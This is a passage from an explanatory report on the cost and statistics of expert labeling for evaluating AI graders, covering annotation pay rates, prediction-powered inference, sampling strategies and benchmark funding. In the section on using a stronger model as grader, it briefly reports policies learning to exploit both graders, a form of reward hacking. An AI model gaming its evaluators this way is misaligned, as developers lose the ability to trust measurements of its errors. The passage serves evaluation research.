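The synthetic comparisons matched the simulated judges' preferences only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Labels this noisy can still help training if there are enough of them, but a trusted set needs more accurate ones. If 41% of the labels are wrong and a grader's mistakes are unrelated to those errors, a perfect grader would score 59% and one that is right 80% of the time would score 55.4%. The 20-point gap between them would shrink to less than 4 points.

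The label errors may also be systematic. If a policy makes the same mistake in most of its answers, the method labels the mistake as the better answer. The method also skips many open-ended prompts, because good answers to them differ. For example, it rejected a request to describe the life and reign of Charles II but accepted one for synonyms of "tenacious". Developers most need expert verdicts on prompts without a single right answer.

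Developers can also put errors into correct outputs, so that they know which version is wrong. Han and colleagues had a language model introduce flaws such as arithmetic slips, missing cases and mismatched units into correct reasoning about math problems. The reward model they trained scored the original above the flawed version in 99.2% of held-out pairs, and in 97.8% of those with arithmetic slips.

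Planting errors can produce any number of wrong outputs, however accurate the policy is. But a set that a grader gets almost entirely right is already saturated, and planted errors include only the kinds that someone thought of. Han and colleagues say they don't claim the result extends beyond errors made this way. A grader that fails on planted errors probably has a serious problem, but one that passes may still miss what the current policy gets wrong.

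Developers can also use a stronger model in place of the experts, as Landesberg and Narayan did with GPT-5. This is often enough to show that something has changed, but it fails when the stronger model makes the same mistakes as the grader or when the policy has learned to exploit both, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Developers can check for these failures by having experts label a random sample of the outputs that the stronger model has already judged, including some on which it agrees with the grader.

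## What expert labels cost and how far statistics can reduce the bill

Every refresh needs experts to label at least some current outputs. A developer can estimate the yearly bill with one formula:

yearly cost = labels per refresh × experts per label × hours per label × hourly rate × refreshes per year

If an expert takes 20 minutes per output and charges $100 an hour, the 4,920 random labels needed to measure a false-accept rate when 5% of outputs are wrong would cost about $164,000. If the developer can draw a sample in which a quarter of the outputs are wrong, 984 labels would cover as many wrong outputs for about $32,800, but the estimate would be equally precise only if the sampling weights are fairly even. With two experts per output and four refreshes a year, the annual costs would be about $1.3 million and $262,000.

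### What projects have paid

Published costs per label vary by a factor of several hundred. At the cheap end, *LexPilot* (2026), a test of legal chatbots for Chinese civil cases, paid two experts with master's degrees in law $15 an hour. Each checked 800 short consultations in 15 hours, or about one a minute. *SafeTutors* (2026), which tests AI tutors, paid undergraduates $5 an hour and doctoral students $15. *MRMR* (2025), a test of document retrieval in specialist subjects, paid $7.

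Professional work costs far more to judge. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) had experts from 44 occupations compare work products from their own occupation, such as spreadsheets and slide decks. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) had 47 business experts grade six models' answers to 413 questions about running European companies. The answers averaged about 7,500 words, and grading them took more than 4,000 hours.

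| Project | What one person judged | Time | Hourly pay | Cost per judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SafeTutors* (undergraduates) | A single tutoring exchange | 2.5 minutes | $5 | $0.21 |
| *LexPilot* | Whether a consultation was complete | 1.1 minutes | $15 | $0.28 |
| *MRMR* | A test question, with validation | 14 minutes | $7 | $1.63 |
| Arnal and colleagues | A long business answer | 50 minutes | Monthly stipend | Not reported |
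| Patwardhan and colleagues | A work product | 109 minutes | About $47 | $86 |

At $86 per label, the two refreshes in the example would cost about $423,000 and $85,000. The $86 rate is probably too low, because Patwardhan and colleagues calculated it from median US wages but recruited people who would normally earn more. *ProfBench* (2025), which recruited 38 people with doctorates, MBAs or equivalent experience, often paid more per hour than full-time jobs in their professions.

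The more experts disagree, the more of them each label needs. In GDPval, two experts agreed on 71% of comparisons. GDPval used three experts per sample, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model at over an hour each. In EuroExec, two experts' overall scores for the same answer had a correlation of only 0.29. By the usual formula for averaging raters, each answer would need about ten experts for the average score to reach a reliability of 0.8. For the share of a question's checklist that an answer fulfilled, the correlation was 0.52, and four experts would be enough.

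Narrower questions may reduce disagreement further. *DRBench Pro* (2026) asked ten annotators with PhD-level training whether research reports contained specific pieces of knowledge. Two people labeled each item independently, with an initial kappa of 0.84, and a third settled disagreements. But the 3,695 items came from only 12 reports. If verdicts on the same report have a correlation of even 0.05, those items carry about as much information as 226 independent ones.

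The cost per label probably rises as policies improve, because tasks get longer, errors take more effort to find, and fewer people can find them. None of these projects timed the same experts on weaker and stronger models' outputs, so the size of the effect is unknown. Some evidence on pay comes from *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), which analyzed data on more than 1,000 professionals working through micro1, a company that supplies expert labor to AI developers. On average, they earned 15% to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. This premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest, after controlling for field, credentials and experience.

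The time each label takes probably affects the bill more than the rate of pay does. A 28% higher rate would raise the $164,000 bill to about $210,000, while increasing the time per label from 20 minutes to GDPval's 109 would raise it to about $894,000.

### Slow labels and experts who leave

At 20 minutes each, 4,920 labels take 1,640 hours. Ten experts each working ten hours a week would need about 16 weeks. MRMR's annotation and validation took three months, even though each question needed only 14 minutes. One reason may be that the project advised annotators to do no more than ten questions a day.

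A developer can delay the release of a finished policy until the labels arrive, and the labels will still describe the model being released. If the policy is still in training, it will have changed by then, and at the speed of Wang's experiments the labels could be out of date within a day. The developer can pause training or pay for small, fast batches of labels, which reveal only large changes.

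The experts may also leave. Arnal and colleagues let contributors stop at any time, and warn that as the organization loses access to its experts, adding newer models becomes less feasible without repeating the whole study. A new panel might be stricter or more lenient than the old one. When the team recalculated the results using only the ten harshest or the ten most lenient graders, the models stayed in roughly the same order, but their scores changed. Such changes are tolerable for ranking models but a bigger problem for tracking a grader's false-accept rate.

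Sometimes a smaller study is enough. Arnal and colleagues calculated that about 100 of their 413 questions would typically have been enough to rank the six models at the 1% significance level, saving about three-quarters of the grading time. Measuring how often a grader accepts rare errors takes many more labels.

### Combining a few labels with many grades

Automated grades cost little, so statisticians have looked for ways to use large numbers of them to stretch a small number of expert labels. The best-known method is prediction-powered inference. Count an acceptance as 1 and a rejection as 0. The estimate is then

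accuracy = grader's average verdict on unlabeled outputs + average of (expert's verdict − grader's verdict) on labeled outputs

The second term corrects the grader's bias. If the labeled outputs are a random sample from the same policy as the unlabeled ones, the estimate is right on average, however bad the grader is. A bad grader only makes it less precise:

variance = variance of grader's verdicts / N + variance of (expert − grader) / n

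Here *N* is the number of unlabeled outputs and *n* the number of labeled ones.

In the first example, the grader accepted 62% of the 200 labeled outputs and the experts accepted 60%. If the grader accepts 64% of another 10,000 outputs from the same policy, subtracting that 2-point difference gives an estimated accuracy of 62%. The standard error is 2.7 points, compared with 3.5 for the 200 labels alone. Without the grader, the experts would have had to label about 333 outputs to get the same standard error.

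A refinement gives the grader's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. In this example the best weight is about 0.7, and the 200 labels are then equivalent to about 390.

This method estimates the policy's accuracy, not the grader's false-accept rate. To estimate the false-accept rate with fewer expert labels, a developer would need a second grader that predicts which outputs the experts will reject. The second grader would help only insofar as it catches errors the first one misses.

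### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues prove that for pass-or-fail verdicts and randomly chosen labels, no unbiased method can beat the weighted version. However many outputs the grader scores, the labels can't be worth more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times their number, where ρ is the correlation between the expert's and the grader's verdicts. Their main theorem concerns graders that agree with the experts at least half the time but no more often than the policy is right. For these, ρ² is at most one half, so the grader can at best double the value of each label.

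For example, suppose a policy is 95% accurate and a grader agrees with experts 95% of the time. Out of 1,000 outputs, the policy gets 50 wrong and the grader misjudges 50. In the best case, the grader rejects all 50 wrong outputs and also 50 correct ones. Its 900 acceptances are then all right, but only half of its 100 rejections are. The uncertainty about those 100 outputs leaves 53% of the original variance, so each expert label is worth 1.9 labels used without the grader. More generally, a grader that meets the theorem's condition makes at least as many mistakes as there are wrong outputs. It must therefore reject at least as many correct outputs as wrong ones, so at most half of its rejections are right.

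The saving can be much smaller when the grader judges answers by comparing them with its own and the policy answers correctly every question the grader does, plus some others. Dorner and colleagues show that each expert label is then worth at most 1.125 labels used without the grader.

The saving can also shrink as a policy improves. In the earlier example with two policies, the grader could make each expert label worth up to 2.2 labels when the policy was 60% accurate. This was possible because the grader's agreement was well above the policy's accuracy. Once the policy is 95% accurate, each label is worth at most 1.06.

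Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on real models from 2024 and earlier. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, they replaced the answer key with a judge model's answers. The best possible factor stayed below 2 except when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. It often stayed below 2 even when the judge was somewhat stronger than the model it judged. On MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot responses, the factor for GPT-4's verdicts came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped, but not enough to push the factor above 2 for frontier models.

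The theorem's condition compares the grader's agreement with expert labels to the policy's accuracy, so the limit doesn't apply where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If a grader accepts 95% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones from a policy that is 80% accurate, each expert label can be worth up to 3.7 labels used without the grader. Reference answers could help a grader reach that accuracy.

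The limit also assumes that the developer randomly picks which outputs to label. In the example with 1,000 outputs, a developer who knew that the grader never accepts a wrong output could have experts label only rejected ones. Each label would then be worth 19 random ones. But to know that the grader never accepts a wrong output, the developer would have to have accepted outputs labeled too.

Dorner and colleagues found little benefit from dividing the questions by subject. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the factor stayed below 2 in all 57 MMLU subjects.

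### Choosing labels and limiting error rates

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out how to divide a budget between a cheap rater and an expensive one. If the developer picks outputs for the expensive rater at random, the best share to pick is

share = √( (cheap cost / expensive cost) × D / (V − D) )

For pass-or-fail verdicts, *D* is how often the two raters disagree, and *V* is accuracy × (1 − accuracy). If *D* is close to *V* or larger, the cheap rater doesn't help, and the whole budget should go to the expensive one. A second version of the method sends the expensive rater more of the outputs on which the cheap rater's verdict seems uncertain.

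The team tested this by estimating how often an AI rater would prefer GPT-4's response to Claude 2.1's. The second version reached a typical error of 5 points with about 40% of the usual budget. That saves more than a factor of 2, but the conditions were favorable. No humans labeled the responses. The "expensive" rater was the majority vote of ten runs of Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one was a small model fine-tuned to predict Gemini's verdicts. The team also set the method's parameters using comparisons between other chatbots. The gains were smaller when it instead spent the first 200 labels on estimating those parameters.

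Using an older policy's parameters can turn the saving into a loss. Suppose a grade costs 10 cents and an expert label $33. For the earlier policy in the two-policy example, under the formula, the developer should label about 6% of outputs, which saves 39% compared with using only experts. For the later policy, the grader disagrees with the experts on 5.9% of outputs, while *V* is only 0.0475, so the developer should stop using the grader. Continuing to label 6% of outputs would cost 29% more than using only experts for the same precision. Switching to a plain average of the expert labels would avoid most of that loss, but it would not save anything compared with using only experts.

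The estimate would still be unbiased, because the correction comes from current outputs chosen with known probabilities. Using the old labels for the correction itself is worse. The grader's estimate of the earlier policy's accuracy was 10.8 points too high. Subtracting that from the later policy's reported 97.1% gives 86.3%, much further from the true 95% than the uncorrected score.

*Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, by Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, is more directly about the purpose of a trusted set, which is to measure how well a grader agrees with people. It derives a bound on the number of human labels this takes and proposes seven ways of choosing the outputs to label. The best result was a 41% relative improvement over random sampling in the precision of the intraclass correlation, a measure of how closely two sets of ratings match. That doesn't translate directly into 41% fewer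 labels, and it doesn't show how well the methods would measure a false-accept rate.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that saves labels by ruling out implausible error rates for the grader. The method estimates the policy's failure rate and the grader's two error rates together, keeping each error rate within a range calculated from the expert labels. This makes the estimate vary less when labels are scarce, but adds a small bias. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot responses, the method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as prediction-powered inference. A version that treats outputs separately according to the grader's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%.

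The method assumes that the labeled and unlabeled outputs come from the same model. If a developer took the ranges from an older model, those ranges could exclude the true error rates. Shen and colleagues show, for the simpler case where each rate is fixed at a single value, that a wrong value leaves a bias that more data can't remove. When failures are rare, the true-accept rate, which is the share of correct outputs the grader accepts, matters most. If 5% of outputs are wrong, a 1-point error in that rate shifts the estimated accuracy 19 times as much as a 1-point error in the false-accept rate.

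Old labels are fairly safe for deciding which current outputs to label, as long as every output keeps some chance of selection, because a mistake in that choice mostly wastes money. Using old labels to estimate the grader's current error rates is much riskier.

### Reference answers and rubrics

Developers can also save money by paying experts to write material that graders can reuse, such as reference answers. Suppose a reference answer takes an hour to write and cuts the time to label each output from 20 minutes to 5. At $100 an hour, the answer costs $100 and saves $25 per label, so it pays for itself after four labels.

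PaperBench took this approach much further. Starace and colleagues worked with an author of each of 20 research papers to write a detailed rubric, which took several weeks per paper. Together the rubrics have 8,316 requirements, each narrow enough for an expert who knows the paper to check in under 15 minutes. An automated judge can use the same rubrics to grade any new agent's attempt. A more expensive judge added little. OpenAI's o1 cost $830 per paper and had an F1 score of 0.84 against the human grades, while o3-mini cost $66 and had a score of 0.83.

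The rubric removes the need to work out what a good attempt contains, but the human-graded attempts used to check the judge can still go stale.

Reference answers also save less when a question has many good answers. EuroExec's experts wrote model answers to 33 questions. For 32 of these, Arnal and colleagues compared the AI answers with the experts' using two standard measures of word overlap, ROUGE and BLEU. ROUGE's correlation with the experts' scores was only 0.37 and BLEU's was 0.27, too low for either to replace a person.

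### Who pays for harder items

Esposito and Zhang argue that measuring AI progress will keep getting more expensive. In their economic model, a test item is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best current models, and it loses value as developers learn to optimize for it. They also assume that the cost of writing an item rises faster and faster with its difficulty, because few people can write the hardest ones. Replacing outdated items therefore costs more each time models improve.

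The argument depends mostly on the second assumption, and the evidence for it is limited. The micro1 data show that harder tasks pay better at one point in time, not that costs accelerate as models improve, and they come from a company that sells this kind of labor. EuroExec offers some independent evidence that hard items take effort. Each question or its checklist had to be revised until a small Claude model fulfilled no more than 60% of the requirements, which took about 30 attempts on average.

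The argument applies less neatly to trusted sets, because the current policy already produces outputs that are difficult for a grader, so nobody has to invent them. Experts have to find what is wrong with those outputs. That may also become harder as policies improve, but Esposito and Zhang's model doesn't include this possibility.

Esposito and Zhang also argue that companies will spend too little on good tests, because much of the benefit goes to others. Suppose a shared test would be worth $100,000 to each of ten companies and would cost $164,000 to build. It would be worth building, but no company would pay for it alone. They therefore recommend sustained public or quasi-public funding. The live test items would be kept secret, but the procedures used to create them would be open to inspection.

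Prompts, rubrics and reference answers suit this kind of shared funding because many developers can use them. Verdicts on an unreleased model's outputs are useful mainly to the company training it, so that company will usually have to pay for them.
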